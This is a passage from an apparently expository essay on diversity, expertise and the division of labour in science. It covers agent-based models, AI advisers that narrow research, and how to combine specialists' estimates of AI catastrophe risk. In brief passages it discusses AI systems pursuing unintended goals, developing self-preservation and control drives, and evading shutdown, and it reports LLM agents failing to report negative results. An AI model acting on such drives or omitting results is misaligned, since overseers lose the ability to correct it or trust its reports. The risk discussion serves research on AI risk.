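Hong and Page's defenders reply that none of this affects the main finding. Daniel Kuehn, in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017), calls Thompson's mathematical criticisms "incorrect, misleading, or irrelevant" to whether the theorem is valid. That is too strong, because the counterexample does refute the theorem as published. But one extra assumption fixes this, and Grim and colleagues report that Page had already added a sufficient one in 2007. They regard the simulation as the core of Hong and Page's paper, and their own runs confirm its result. Hong and Page had also acknowledged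 that the best agents are identical only in the simplified version of the theorem they published, and merely similar in the general version.

Thompson also objects that random teams do well because they are random, not because they are diverse. Hong and Page measured the diversity of two rules by the share of positions in which their numbers differ. When Thompson built teams with the highest possible diversity by this measure, they did worse than the median random team. But the measure counts (1, 4, 11) and (4, 11, 1) as completely different, although agents with those rules get stuck at the same points. Grim and colleagues instead built teams whose rules covered as many different numbers as possible, and these teams clearly beat the random ones. So the advantage does come from diversity, when diversity is measured by how many different places a team can look.

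Thompson's criticism of how people have used the result is harder to answer. Page's 2007 book *The Difference* advised employers hiring two hundred people from a pool of thousands not to simply rank them by ability, and claimed the result was as certain as 1 + 1 = 2. Others have cited the result to support a diversity requirement at UCLA and, in a brief to the US Supreme Court, diversity in the armed forces. The model does not include race or gender. Hong and Page discuss the claim that a person's background shapes how she approaches problems, but warn that groups with varied backgrounds often have more conflict and poorer communication. According to *The Diversity Gap*, quantitative studies of people sometimes find that diversity improves a group's knowledge, but often find no effect or a negative one.

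### When skill carries over to the next problem

Hong and Page's simulation tests agents on the same ring they then have to search, whereas a real employer tests applicants on one problem and then gives them another. The values on different rings are unrelated. When Grim and colleagues looked at the best rules on 100 random rings, each of the 12 numbers appeared about equally often, so the best agents on a ring were only the luckiest. They argue that an expert must also do well on new questions of the same kind. For example, an expert on the fuel efficiency of cars made in 2016 should be able to judge the 2017 models too.

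To make skill carry over, they smoothed the rings by giving random values only to some points and joining these with straight lines, so that neighboring points had similar values. The smoothing factor is the average distance between the random points. On smoothed rings, the same numbers kept appearing in the best rules. At a factor of 6, nearly all of these rules included 1, which lets an agent climb a slope to its top, and 12, which lets it jump across a dip. An agent's score on one ring now helped predict its score on another.

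When rules used numbers up to 12, teams of the best agents beat random teams once the smoothing factor exceeded 4, but only slightly. At a factor of 6 they averaged 76.0 and the random teams 75.6, whereas random teams had won by 2.3 points on unsmoothed rings. Skill began to carry over from one ring to another before the best teams started to win. At factors of 1 to 3, almost every top rule included the number 1, yet random teams still did better. A skilled expert may therefore add little to a team of similar experts.

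Other changes restored the random teams' advantage. At a smoothing factor of 8, they won again when the numbers went up to 24 instead of 12. As a rough rule, random teams do better when the largest number is at least three times the smoothing factor. Random teams also gained when all members searched from the same point at once and the team continued from the best solution anyone had found, although Hong and Page had reported that this made no apparent difference. Random agents did better in larger teams and the best agents did better in smaller ones, but mixed teams were in many respects better than either.

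*Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* reaches a more pessimistic conclusion from another replication. It accepts that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but finds that Hong and Page's models give no reliable evidence of when it does. Grim and colleagues also advise against basing policy on these results without studying real groups.

The simulations give a good reason to ask whether a person's expertise transfers to a new problem before deferring to her on it. The best agent in Hong and Page's typical run scored 87.3, but on a new random ring it would probably score about 85.6, like an agent picked at random. The ten best agents from the first ring would likewise be about average on the new one, and they would all look in the same few places. A record of success justifies deference only if success on earlier problems of that kind has predicted success on later ones. This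 is difficult to check when few comparable problems have been settled, as with many questions about AI risk.

Many questions that people refer to experts have only two possible answers, and a ring is a poor model of those. In *Diversity and expertise in binary classification problems*, Duijf models them with agents who each consult several sources and follow the majority. In one example, each agent consults three of 18 sources, four of which are right 60 percent of the time and the rest 59 percent. Three experts who consult only the four best sources are each right 64.8 percent of the time, and so is their majority, because their sources overlap so much. Three agents who consult only the other sources, with none in common, are each right 63.4 percent of the time, but their majority is right 69.6 percent of the time. If the four best sources were right 90 percent of the time and the others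 50 percent, the experts would be right 97 percent of the time and the agents who consulted only the other sources would be right half the time.

Duijf then simulated teams of nine whose members each consulted five sources. Diverse teams did better than expert teams when the sources were right 70 or 75 percent of the time on average, and worse when the average was 55 or 60 percent. When the members shared only their opinions, the expert team was never more than 1.7 percentage points better than its best member. So when many sources are poor, it makes sense to listen to experts, but asking several experts who rely on the same sources adds little.

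### Scientists with fixed skills

Hong and Page's agents all work on the same problem and cannot change their rules. Kitcher's chemists also share a problem, but they can choose their method. Ryan Muldoon, who built the epistemic landscape model with Weisberg, reversed Kitcher's arrangement in *Diversity, rationality, and the division of cognitive labor* (2017) by supposing that scientists have fixed skills and look for problems those skills can solve.

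Reviewers disagree about whether this proposal includes a new formal model. *Scientific Collaboration and Collaborative Knowledge*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, finds only suggestions for adding collaboration to existing models. *Scientific Collaboration and Collective Knowledge*, a review from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, describes a new model in which learning a skill and buying equipment have fixed costs and collaboration has a variable cost. In earlier models, including Weisberg and Muldoon's, scientists could acquire new skills at no cost.

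The time it takes to acquire skills and equipment can explain why scientists collaborate. Suppose a chemist needs X-ray pictures for some of her projects. Learning the technique would take her 24 months and setting up the equipment another 6, while working with someone who already has both would take her 3 months per project. She should learn the technique only if she expects to use it in more than ten projects. If the technique became harder and took 54 months to learn, she would need more than 20. Collaboration should become more common as skills take longer to learn. Muldoon presents the reversed approach as a better explanation of the growth of collaboration.

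Muldoon's reversed approach also explains why scientists move between fields. Kitcher's chemists can only switch methods, but Muldoon's can keep their method and apply it to another molecule, perhaps in biology. Prizes would then affect their choice of problem more than their choice of method.

Fixed skills do not guarantee a varied team. If Hong and Page's agents could choose among rings, each would do best on a ring that suited its numbers, and agents with similar numbers would gather on the same one. Researchers who choose their own partners may also form the wrong teams. In *The Simple Economics of Discovery* (Banchio and Carnehl 2026), discovery requires matching a problem with a solution, and researchers specialize according to their comparative advantages. The superstar teams that form are not the best arrangement for society.

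## Research communities that rely on the same AI systems

In Muldoon's example, a chemist who needs X-ray pictures can learn the technique or find a colleague who knows it. Many researchers can now ask an AI system instead, and their competitors may be asking the same one. If everyone consults the same system, the community begins to resemble a very dense network, because the system can give a good idea to everyone at once. In a ring network, the idea would spread slowly.

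In Zollman's network models, linked scientists see one another's results. An AI adviser can give many laboratories the same suggestion without sharing any results among them, even if the laboratories have never heard of one another. If one laboratory tries the suggestion and fails, the others learn nothing unless somebody feeds the failure back into the system. Suppose ten laboratories face four equally promising methods. Together they have a 78 percent chance of trying all four if each picks one at random, but they try only one if they all follow the same recommendation.

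Limiting communication would not help laboratories that rely on the same AI system. In Zollman's model, sparse networks protect scientists only because the scientists start with different opinions, and laboratories that take their opinions from one system may all start with the same opinion.

### A simulated community with one adviser

In *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026) simulated such a community to find out when AI advice leads to a harmful monoculture, in which everybody does research in the same way. Their 100 agents search an NK landscape, where the value of each yes-or-no choice depends on other choices. A research strategy, such as one for developing a drug, consists of twenty choices. An AI system can advise on ten "computational" choices, such as how to predict a molecule's properties, but not on the other ten, such as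 how to work with patients. On its own, each agent can change only the choices it specializes in. In the main simulations, these are ten of the twenty, drawn at random.

The agents form a random network. In each round, an agent has a 10 percent chance of looking at its neighbors' strategies and copying the best one. Otherwise it either asks the AI system or tries changing one choice on its own. If agents use AI at a rate of 25 percent, they ask for advice in 22.5 percent of rounds and search on their own in 67.5 percent. An agent adopts a new strategy only if it is better than its current one, and a failed attempt still uses up the round.

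The first adviser gives everyone the same answer, the ten computational choices of whichever agent is doing best at the time. Those choices are only half of that agent's work, and the adviser doesn't account for how they fit with the recipient's other choices. For example, if the leading team predicts doses with software trained on adults, that software may be useless to a team whose trials enroll children.

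The harm depends on how closely the two halves of the problem are connected. In the main simulations, the value of each choice depends on ten choices, including itself. Fazelpour and colleagues varied the share of these ten that were in the same half as the choice itself. When the share was 80 percent or more, low or moderate use of the adviser led communities to better strategies than they found without it. When the share was 70 percent or less, the adviser made little difference at best, and heavy use left communities worse off.

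Variety was measured as the number of choices on which two agents differed, averaged over all pairs and tracked over the whole run. Uniform advice reduced variety by 25 percent on average. This did no harm when the two halves were nearly independent, because the agents were converging on something better. In other cases, agents agreed too early on the leader's choices, or they spent rounds on unsuitable advice instead of finding something for others to copy.

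The adviser always produced quick gains in the first tenth of a run. Agents that could change only five choices on their own kept a small part of these gains to the end. For agents that could change fifteen, the early gains often turned into losses, because they would have explored widely without help. No agent accepted advice that made its own strategy worse, so all of the harm came from the community exploring less.

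### Randomized and personalized advice

Fazelpour and colleagues tested two remedies. One was an adviser that recommends the choices of an agent picked at random from the top tenth, instead of always recommending the leader's. This helped when the two halves of the problem were independent, even when agents asked for advice often. It did not help when the halves were closely connected, because agents then received varied but still unsuitable suggestions.

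The other adviser looks at all twenty of an agent's choices and recommends the one computational change that would most improve its strategy. This personalized advice helped with many kinds of problem, including those where uniform advice was harmful. When agents used it sparingly, the community kept as much variety as a community without AI, or slightly more.

Personalized advice may have done well partly because the adviser searches so well. An agent on its own tests one random change per round, while the adviser compares ten and always picks the best. To separate the effect of better search from that of personalization, Fazelpour and colleagues built an adviser that, like the uniform adviser, copies all ten computational choices from a colleague, but picks the colleague whose choices would suit the asker best. It did much better than the uniform adviser, so fitting advice to the agent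 helps. But this adviser, too, can predict perfectly how untested combinations will turn out, which no real system can do. Fazelpour and colleagues also tried a personalized adviser that sometimes recommended a random change, and it did only slightly worse.

When the two halves were completely independent, personalized advice lost some of its value and the randomized adviser did slightly better. In that case, the ten computational choices all depend on one another, which gives them about 93 peaks on average, and an adviser that recommends one change at a time leads each agent to a nearby peak. An adviser that could recommend two changes at once did better. Communities also gained more from AI when agents specialized mainly in the choices the adviser could not help with.

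The simulated agents can tell at once whether a suggestion is good. Real researchers often want advice because they cannot judge for themselves, so they might lose years to a bad suggestion instead of one round. The model also leaves out competition for credit. Such competition might reduce the harm, because the scientists in Strevens's model would have a reason to avoid a method if they knew the adviser was recommending it to all their rivals.

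### Language models searching for equations

Simulated agents follow a modeler's rules, and language models may behave differently. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight of Teamwork*, tested teams of language models on 100 problems that required finding an equation to fit data, half using rearranged physics equations and half using synthetic ones. Each agent saw a description of the variables and five rows of data, then wrote a short discussion and proposed an equation. All the agents ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model from 2024.

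Every team could call the model 50 times per problem, usually with five agents working for ten rounds. Shi and colleagues then picked the equation that best fit the training data and scored it on data not given to the agents. The score is logarithmic, so a gain of 1 means the error is ten times smaller. The table compares each arrangement with five agents that worked without access to one another's work, with 95 percent intervals for the differences.

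| Arrangement | What an agent reads besides its own earlier answers | Median number of different equation forms per problem | Score compared with five independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, 50 rounds | Nothing | 2 | −0.43 (−0.63 to −0.27) |
| Ring | The latest answer from the agent before it | 2 | −0.33 (−0.49 to −0.18) |
| Star | The central agent's answer, or everyone's if it is the central agent | 5 | +0.03 (−0.08 to +0.13) |
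| Complete | The previous answers of all four others | 7 | +0.10 (−0.08 to +0.34) |
| Five independent agents | Nothing | 8.5 | 0 |

The ring network roughly doubled the error. The star and the complete network may have slightly reduced or increased it, since both intervals include zero. Dividing the 50 calls among ten independent agents instead of giving them all to one had the largest effect, a gain of 0.70, which cut the error to about a fifth. The median gain was only 0.11, so a minority of problems accounted for much of the improvement.

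The ring's poor result may not contradict Zollman's finding that the ring was the most reliable of his three networks, because his ring works differently. His scientists all work at once and share new evidence with two neighbors. In this experiment the agents took turns, and each read what the agent before it had just written. This ring works much like a single agent rereading its own answers, and both arrangements produced only two forms of equation on a typical problem. The agents also never learned how well their equations fit, so they exchanged proposals and arguments instead of results.

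How a team chose its final answer mattered as much as who talked to whom. When Shi and colleagues considered only equations from the last round, the complete network scored 0.75 below the independent agents instead of 0.10 above them, although the equations had not changed. Perhaps the connected agents had abandoned their better ideas by then, but the experiment did not test this. Shi and colleagues also found no consistent link between the number of different forms a team produced and its final score, so the table does not show that more variety led to better equations.

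Most of these equations were poor. Groups of ten independent agents did better than predicting the average on 38 of the 100 problems, and groups of five did so on 19. Shi and colleagues also tested a newer model, GPT-5.6 Terra, on 41 problems with its reasoning turned off. The ring network again did worse than independent agents, by 1.18, and the results for the other networks were again unclear.

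Shi and colleagues point out that their arrangements differ in timing as well as in connections, so they cannot attribute the results to the shape of the network alone. They call the comparisons between networks exploratory and did not repeat the runs to see how much the results vary by chance. They do not claim that any one network is best for scientific research.

Other experiments suggest that language models tend to crowd together. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) compares 13 populations of language models with a human benchmark under weak and strong social influence. *Absorbing State Phase Transitions in Multi-Agent Search* (2026) reports that agents with more reasoning ability did at least as well individually but herded onto the most informative paths, so they gained less from communicating. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's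 choices more random, widened the search. Agents often failed to report negative results, which could have ruled out wrong hypotheses.

More communication among copies of the same model may add little if the model has few unusual ideas. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, had 6,749 scientists judge ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. They concluded that current AI is poor at departing from existing work or contradicting it.

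### Mavericks and conferences for AI agents

Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026), in *A Society of Researchers*, use the older models to design a community made up entirely of AI agents. In their system, called Research City, agents acting as principal investigators write proposals, a panel of AI judges scores them, and the highest-scoring ones receive computing resources. A human "mayor" sets the budgets and issues the calls for proposals. Unlike Kitcher's philosopher-monarch, the mayor does not assign anyone to a project.

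The model borrows two types of agent from Weisberg and Muldoon: mavericks, who propose risky work, and followers, who extend work that already shows results. It adds skeptics, who propose replications and compete for the same funds as the other agents. It also uses the idea, from Zollman and from Lazer and Friedman, that sharing every result immediately can make a community agree too early. The agents therefore present their work to one another at periodic conferences, which gives different approaches time to develop before everyone sees which is ahead.

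These roles may not produce real variety. Asaria and colleagues themselves write that language-model agents start out alike even across different model families, and they cite a study in which about 95 percent of 4,000 generated research ideas were duplicates. Two agents told to be mavericks may propose the same risky idea. When the mayor asked for better ways to train language models, the labs converged on one technique, building a model from a smaller one that was already trained. One lab reported that this gave the same quality with about 30 percent less computing, but not all the labs that tested the claim agreed.

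Asaria and colleagues have not yet compared their community with an unorganized group of agents or with one that a planner directs, and nobody outside has reviewed the community's papers. They suggest that it could be used to test how many mavericks a community needs, since designers can change the mix of agents and run it again, which no human funding agency can do. The answer would apply first to communities of AI agents.

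### Whether AI has narrowed human science

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, looked for a narrowing of research topics in 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences, published between 1980 and 2025. They trained a language model to recognize papers that used AI, and it identified 310,957 (0.75 percent). They then placed the papers in a mathematical space where similar papers are close together, and found that random batches of AI papers covered 4.63 percent less area than batches of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22 percent less likely to cite one another than papers that cited the same non-AI paper, which suggests that they built on one another's work less.

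Researchers who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. Each scientist may therefore have good reason to use AI even if the community loses some variety, which is the sort of conflict that interested Kitcher. But Hao and colleagues say they cannot fully establish that AI caused these differences. They found that AI papers concentrated in areas with plenty of data, so the narrowing could have happened even if researchers had not consulted the same AI systems. Most of their evidence concerns older kinds of machine learning, and they call their analysis of the period since 2023 preliminary. Papers that share a method may also look alike because they use the same words. Since AI papers were less than 1 percent of the total, their narrower range is weak evidence about the range of science as a whole.

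Later work on the period since ChatGPT's release points the other way. Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, followed 775,323 scientists, mostly in biomedical fields. The average number of fields in which a scientist published rose from 2.3 in 2022 to 2.8 in 2025, 15.6 percent above the earlier trend. Scientists whose writing showed the strongest signs of AI assistance already worked in the most fields before 2023, and the gap between them and other scientists widened afterward. Zheng and colleagues do not claim that AI was the cause.

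The range of topics each scientist studies can grow while the community's range shrinks. Suppose four scientists each study a different topic. If AI helps each of them work on two topics, and they all choose the same two, each scientist's range doubles and the community's halves. Zheng and colleagues' other measurements suggest that this did not happen, since papers in major fields were spread more evenly over about 3,000 topics after 2022 than before.

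Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, measured the variety of research in whole disciplines using the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. For each year, they calculated how much the scientific terms in random pairs of papers overlapped. Variety hardly changed in physics and mathematics. It fell steadily in computer science, but the decline began well before 2022 and slowed slightly after 2021. The researchers attribute the decline to the field's growing concentration on subjects such as deep learning.

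In the health and life sciences, variety seemed to fall faster after 2022. Much of this came from standard passages about licenses, open-source disclosures and authors' roles, which more and more papers include. When Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 common phrases of this kind, most of the decline disappeared. Readers of an earlier count that included these phrases could easily have attributed to language models a decline that came largely from changes in journals' formatting.

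An average over a whole discipline could miss narrowing in a small field where most researchers use the same AI system. It could also miss the kind of narrowing that Fazelpour and colleagues simulated, in which all the agents work on one problem and lose variety only in how they approach it. Two teams studying the same disease would use many of the same terms even if they chose different methods. Researchers would have to compare the methods of laboratories that consult the same AI system with those of laboratories that consult different ones or none to detect a loss of variety in methods.

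## Dividing the questions about AI risk among specialists

In most of these models, scientists spread out over different approaches to one question. Kitcher's chemists all want the structure of the same molecule, and Zollman's doctors all want to know which of two treatments is better. But to judge how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, people have to combine answers to several questions, including what future systems will be able to do, whether developers can align them (make them pursue the goals people intend), and how governments and companies will respond.

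Suppose two teams have chances of 0.5 and 0.4 of succeeding. If they use rival methods on one problem and cannot both succeed, as Kitcher assumes, the community's chance of getting an answer is 0.9. If they work on separate questions with independent chances of success, and the community needs both answers, its chance of getting them is 0.2.

### Dividing belief as well as work

Kitcher's planner sends the next scientist to the method where she adds most, and this is also a good rule for assigning experts to questions about AI risk. Experts who consult the same sources add little to one another, whatever they are studying. But Kitcher would put a very small community entirely on its best method, whereas a group that judges AI risk needs somebody on every question. Zollman's results transfer less well, because his scientists learn from repeated trials, and nobody can run repeated trials of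 an AI catastrophe.

Frey and Šešelja (2018) are more skeptical. In *What Is the Epistemic Function of Highly Idealized Agent-Based Models of Scientific Inquiry?*, they argue that the results of recent simulations of this kind are not informative about actual science, and that treating them as accounts of what could happen does not make them more valuable. If Frey and Šešelja are right, a case for dividing judgment on AI risk should rest on ordinary probability, which doesn't require a simulated community.

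Specialists on AI risk also have to rely on one another for some of their beliefs. Each of Zollman's doctors forms her own opinion on the whole question from the results she sees. A person judging AI risk cannot assess the evidence on every part of the question herself, so she has to believe some things because a specialist does. Hardwig (1985) opens *Epistemic Dependence* with a list of things he believes without possessing the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that nuclear power plants are not safe enough.

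### Putting a divided judgment together

Let A be the claim that developers will build AI systems that carry out long, complicated plans better than people can. Let B be the claim that the most capable systems will pursue goals their developers did not intend. Let C be the claim that institutions will fail to stop these systems before they cause a catastrophe.

A specialist on AI progress gives A a probability of 0.5. An alignment researcher gives B a probability of 0.6 if A is true and 0.1 if it is false. A scholar of institutions gives C a probability of 0.4 if A and B are both true. These numbers illustrate the method and are nobody's forecast. The probability that all three claims are true is

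0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.12

This covers only one route to catastrophe. A complete judgment would add others, such as people deliberately using AI to do harm.

The alignment researcher has to give her probability for B if A is true. If somebody asks her only how likely B is, she will correctly answer 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35. Multiplying that by the other two figures gives 0.07, a little over half the right answer, because 0.35 already allows for the chance that A is false and multiplying by 0.5 allows for it again. The group may not notice the error, since 0.35 doesn't look wrong.

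Her overall figure also depends on her opinion about A, which is outside her specialty. The table shows the result if the group uses her overall figure while still taking 0.5 for A and 0.4 for C from the other specialists.

| What the alignment researcher reports | Her figure for B | Combined answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability if A is true | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Overall probability, if she gives A 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.11 |
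| Overall probability, if she gives A 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| Overall probability, if she gives A 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.03 |

Her combined answer varies almost fourfold with her amateur opinion about AI progress, although her view of alignment is the same in every row. Her answer to the conditional question does not depend on that opinion.

### Where to add people

Suppose the group can afford 12 specialists. Each specialist's estimate has a relative uncertainty, the typical size of the error as a share of the estimate. For illustration, let it be 0.2 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.6 for C. If specialists on the same question make independent errors, averaging n estimates divides the square of the relative uncertainty by n. When the group multiplies the three averages, these squares roughly add up, as long as the errors are not too large. The squared uncertainty of the combined answer is therefore about

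0.2²/a + 0.4²/b + 0.6²/c

where a, b and c are the numbers of specialists on A, B and C. One more person on a question with relative uncertainty r and n people lowers this sum by about r²/n². As with Kitcher's two methods, the best division makes the last person equally useful everywhere. That happens when r/n is the same for each question, so the number of specialists should be proportional to the relative uncertainty. Here it means 2 specialists on A, 4 on B and 6 on C.

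Question C gets the most people, even though the typical error on B is also 0.24. An error of that size changes C's estimate of 0.4 by 60 percent but B's estimate of 0.6 by only 40 percent, and the combined answer changes in the same proportion.

The best division of 12 specialists gives the combined answer a relative uncertainty of about 35 percent. Four specialists on each question would give about 37 percent, and an even division would need about 14 people to match the best division of 12. So a group that can only guess at the uncertainties loses little precision by dividing evenly. A very lopsided division, with ten people on C and one on each of the others, would raise the uncertainty to about 49 percent.

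All of this assumes that the specialists' errors are independent. Suppose everyone working on C relies on the same historical comparison, such as how governments handled nuclear weapons, and that this comparison typically puts all their estimates off by 30 percent in the same direction. The rest of each person's error is independent. Each person's uncertainty of 60 percent, squared, is 0.36, of which the shared error accounts for 0.09 and the individual error for 0.27. Averaging reduces only the individual part. The average of six specialists' estimates has an uncertainty of about 37 percent, and the average of 60 has about 31 percent. Adding more people can't bring it below 30 percent.

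Adding a second method helps more than adding specialists. If three of the six specialists use another comparison that is equally unreliable but has unrelated errors, the group's uncertainty on C falls to 30 percent, the same level an unlimited number of specialists would reach with one method.

Agreement among specialists can therefore be weaker evidence than it seems. The philosopher Dellsén, who discusses conformity among scientists as a source of shared error, argues that a consensus with some dissenters is often better evidence for a layperson than unanimity. If six specialists judging AI risk give matching estimates of C, they might have inquired separately or all read about the same comparison.

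### Telling others which theory the evidence favors

Specialists may also work on the same question but see different evidence, and must then decide what to tell one another. Hallgren and colleagues simulated this in another experiment on the phlogiston and oxygen theories. In the simulation, burning solids always gain mass, as the oxygen theory predicts. Eight agents measure only how much gas the solids take up, and another eight measure only how the solids' mass changes. Every agent gives 95 percent of its attention to its own group and 5 percent to the other.

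The agents always share their predictions about gas and mass under each theory. When they keep their support for the theories private, those who measure mass favor oxygen and those who measure gas favor phlogiston. When they also share how strongly they support each theory, both groups come to favor oxygen. The mass group's opinion is almost the same in both versions, so sharing support mainly affects the gas group, which lacks the decisive evidence.

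The gas group goes wrong because its readings hardly distinguish the theories, which start out predicting the same average gas uptake. In the simulation's settings, the phlogiston theory predicts the uptake slightly more precisely, and the group probably drifts toward it because this small advantage adds up over many rounds.

The correction is also slow. Each round, an agent's support moves 2 percent of the way toward a weighted average in which the other group counts for 5 percent, so the other group's support has a weight of about one thousandth. The mass group still prevails because its evidence for oxygen is much stronger than the gas group's evidence for phlogiston, and its influence accumulates over many rounds.

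Hallgren and colleagues also simulated agents that had only one set of estimates and no rival theories, and the two groups still made different numerical predictions. Different forecasts alone therefore don't show that two groups favor different theories.

AI specialists could have the same trouble. Suppose two groups consider two accounts of how AI systems acquire goals. The groups might agree completely about what each account predicts and still favor opposite accounts, because only one group's experiments can distinguish between the accounts. That group would have to report how strongly its experiments favor one account, as well as what each account predicts.

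The simulation makes several assumptions that may not hold in AI research. One of its two theories fits the facts, and the agents cannot invent a third or report results selectively. They also agree on what the theories and measured quantities mean, and Hallgren and colleagues say they did not model groups with incompatible vocabularies. The agents who receive the decisive evidence measure it correctly. If the mass group's scale were faulty, sharing support would spread its mistake to the gas group just as it spreads correct results.

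### When to look behind a verdict

The gas group could discover a faulty scale only by asking how the mass group had reached its verdict. Strevens addresses this kind of problem in *Reconsidering Authority* (2010), which concerns the weight that scientists give a claim because an authority endorses it. He points out that scientists usually save time and money by judging one another's competence on a small portion of the available evidence, so their trust is provisional. He argues that they should represent the weight they give to authority in a way that lets them revise it later, if new priorities justify a more careful assessment.

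In the example, that means recording the alignment researcher's 0.6 separately and noting that it rests on her word. If somebody later finds that her work concerned only small systems and lowers the figure to 0.3, the group can change the combined answer from 0.12 to 0.06 in one step, whereas a group that had recorded only the combined 0.12 would have to start again.

Strevens's argument also suggests that how carefully to check a specialist's verdict depends on what people will do with it, though he does not propose this rule himself. Suppose a government will act if the combined probability is at least 0.1. With 0.5 for A and 0.4 for C, it will act if the figure for B is at least 0.5. The researcher's 0.6 is close to that line, so it is worth examining her evidence before relying on her. If the government would act at 0.01, the figure for B would have to be below 0.05 to change the decision,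 and a quick judgment of her competence may be enough.

Others can check a specialist's claim only if she can explain it. Gerken (2015), in *The Epistemic Norms of Intra-Scientific Testimony*, argues that a scientist who tells a collaborator something should usually be able to state some of her reasons for believing it. How strong the reasons must be depends on the situation, including the stakes, the urgency and the available evidence. A remark at a dinner party may need less support than a result that colleagues will build on. Gerken suspects that the requirement is sometimes too harsh, but it seems clearly appropriate for a probability that other people will multiply into an estimate of catastrophe.

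People disagree about what the listener should do with those reasons. *Argument Screens Off Authority* argues that it makes sense to consider a famous geologist's reputation when the geologist simply makes a claim, but that a speaker's reputation adds little once the listener fully understands a detailed argument. *Preemptive Authority* argues instead that laypeople should not weigh their own reasons against an expert's judgment. It concedes that laypeople should reject some outrageous expert judgments, but not merely because they are outrageous, since some outrageous judgments are true. Grundmann (2026), in *Expert Authority and the Limits of Critical Thinking*, develops a theory that takes experts' authority seriously while leaving it open to rational scrutiny by laypeople.

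The disagreement matters less when the listener is a specialist in a neighboring question. The scholar of institutions may be unable to judge a technical argument about training, but she can notice that the alignment researcher assumed governments would allow ten years of testing. She knows more about that assumption than the alignment researcher does, so she has a reason to question the figure without claiming to understand alignment better. Deference also requires knowing whom to defer to, so a listener cannot use it to settle a question on which alignment researchers disagree.

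A specialist's reported opinion may also include other people's opinions. *In defence of epistemic modesty* gives an example. Adam gives a claim a probability of 0.8. Beatrice's own view is 0.4, but she averages it with Adam's and reports 0.6. Charlie's own view is also 0.4, and he averages it with the two reported figures to get 0.6. The average of their independent views is 0.53, so Charlie has counted Adam's opinion one and a half times. The remedy is for each person to report her independent view separately from the view she reaches after considering everyone else's. A group that combines specialists' answers needs the independent views.

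### Whether specialists understand one another's questions

The scholar of institutions cannot always leave A and B to others when she estimates the probability of C "if A and B are true." Suppose that governments are equally likely to cooperate on AI or to compete, whether or not A is true. If they compete, developers hurry, so B has a probability of 0.9 given A, and C has a probability of 0.7 given A and B. If they cooperate, the two probabilities are 0.3 and 0.1. The averages across the two cases are 0.6 and 0.4, as in the original example.

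But if A and B are true, governments are three times as likely to be competing as cooperating, because B happens three times as often when they compete. The probability of C is then 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.55, rather than 0.4, and the combined answer is 0.165 instead of 0.12. The scholar can reach 0.55 only if she knows that haste makes alignment harder, which is the alignment researcher's subject. She doesn't need to be able to solve alignment problems, but she does need to know what a failure of alignment would imply about whether governments are competing.

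One survey bears on whether AI experts know this much about each other's work. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses. P(doom) is an informal name for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Most of those contacted had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and others were doctoral students or LinkedIn contacts. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship in Cambridge. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent were safety researchers.

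Field found two clusters of beliefs. People in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off a misbehaving system, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. They also prefer to build highly capable AI sooner. People in the other cluster see AI as an uncontrollable agent. They expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and they think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The clusters overlap, since 77 percent of respondents agreed that researchers should be concerned and 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate the risks.

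These clusters complicate a divided judgment. In the worked example, whether systems will have goals of their own is part of question B, and whether people can turn them off is part of question C. If one general picture of AI shapes a person's answers to both, assigning the questions to different people from the same cluster will not make their errors independent. The group would do better to assign people from both clusters to each question.

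Field also asked respondents how well they knew certain terms. The share who had never heard of a term, or had only heard of it, was much larger for safety concepts than for basic machine learning concepts.

| Concept | Never heard of it, or only heard of it |
|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem | 33% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising systems more capable than people) | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence (the tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same means, such as self-preservation) | 63% |
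| Coherent extrapolated volition (designing AI to do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed) | 77% |
| Machine learning algorithms | 0% |
| Logistic regression | 2% |
| Empirical risk minimization | 43% |
| Markov random fields | 41% |

The gap runs in both directions, because safety researchers knew somewhat less about the more advanced machine learning concepts than their colleagues did.

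People who knew the safety terms were also more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 percent agreed that people can always turn AI systems off, compared with 41 percent of the others. Field suggests that skepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. The evidence for this is weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that the risks are overstated, which accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation. People may also read the safety literature because they are already worried.

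Field's experiment gives the explanation little support. Respondents read one of four short texts (three warnings about advanced technology and one ordinary news story about AI) and then rated the same statements again. Their opinions moved slightly toward concern, but too little for Field to claim an effect. But a few minutes of reading cannot replace knowledge of a field, so the result does not rule out the explanation.

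The sample may also be unrepresentative. Only about a tenth of the people contacted replied, and those interested in AI safety may have been more likely to do so. The average ratings that Field reports for safety researchers could all have come from just seven people. The answers date from early 2025 at the latest, and Field notes that new developments can quickly change experts' beliefs.

Safety researchers know the safety concepts and are only slightly behind on machine learning, which is a reason to have them combine everyone's answers. However, they were also the most worried group in the survey, and most of them had attended the same fellowship. If they share a mistake, putting them in charge of the whole calculation could carry it into every part. A safer arrangement is for them to explain the questions to the other specialists, who would each supply their own figure.

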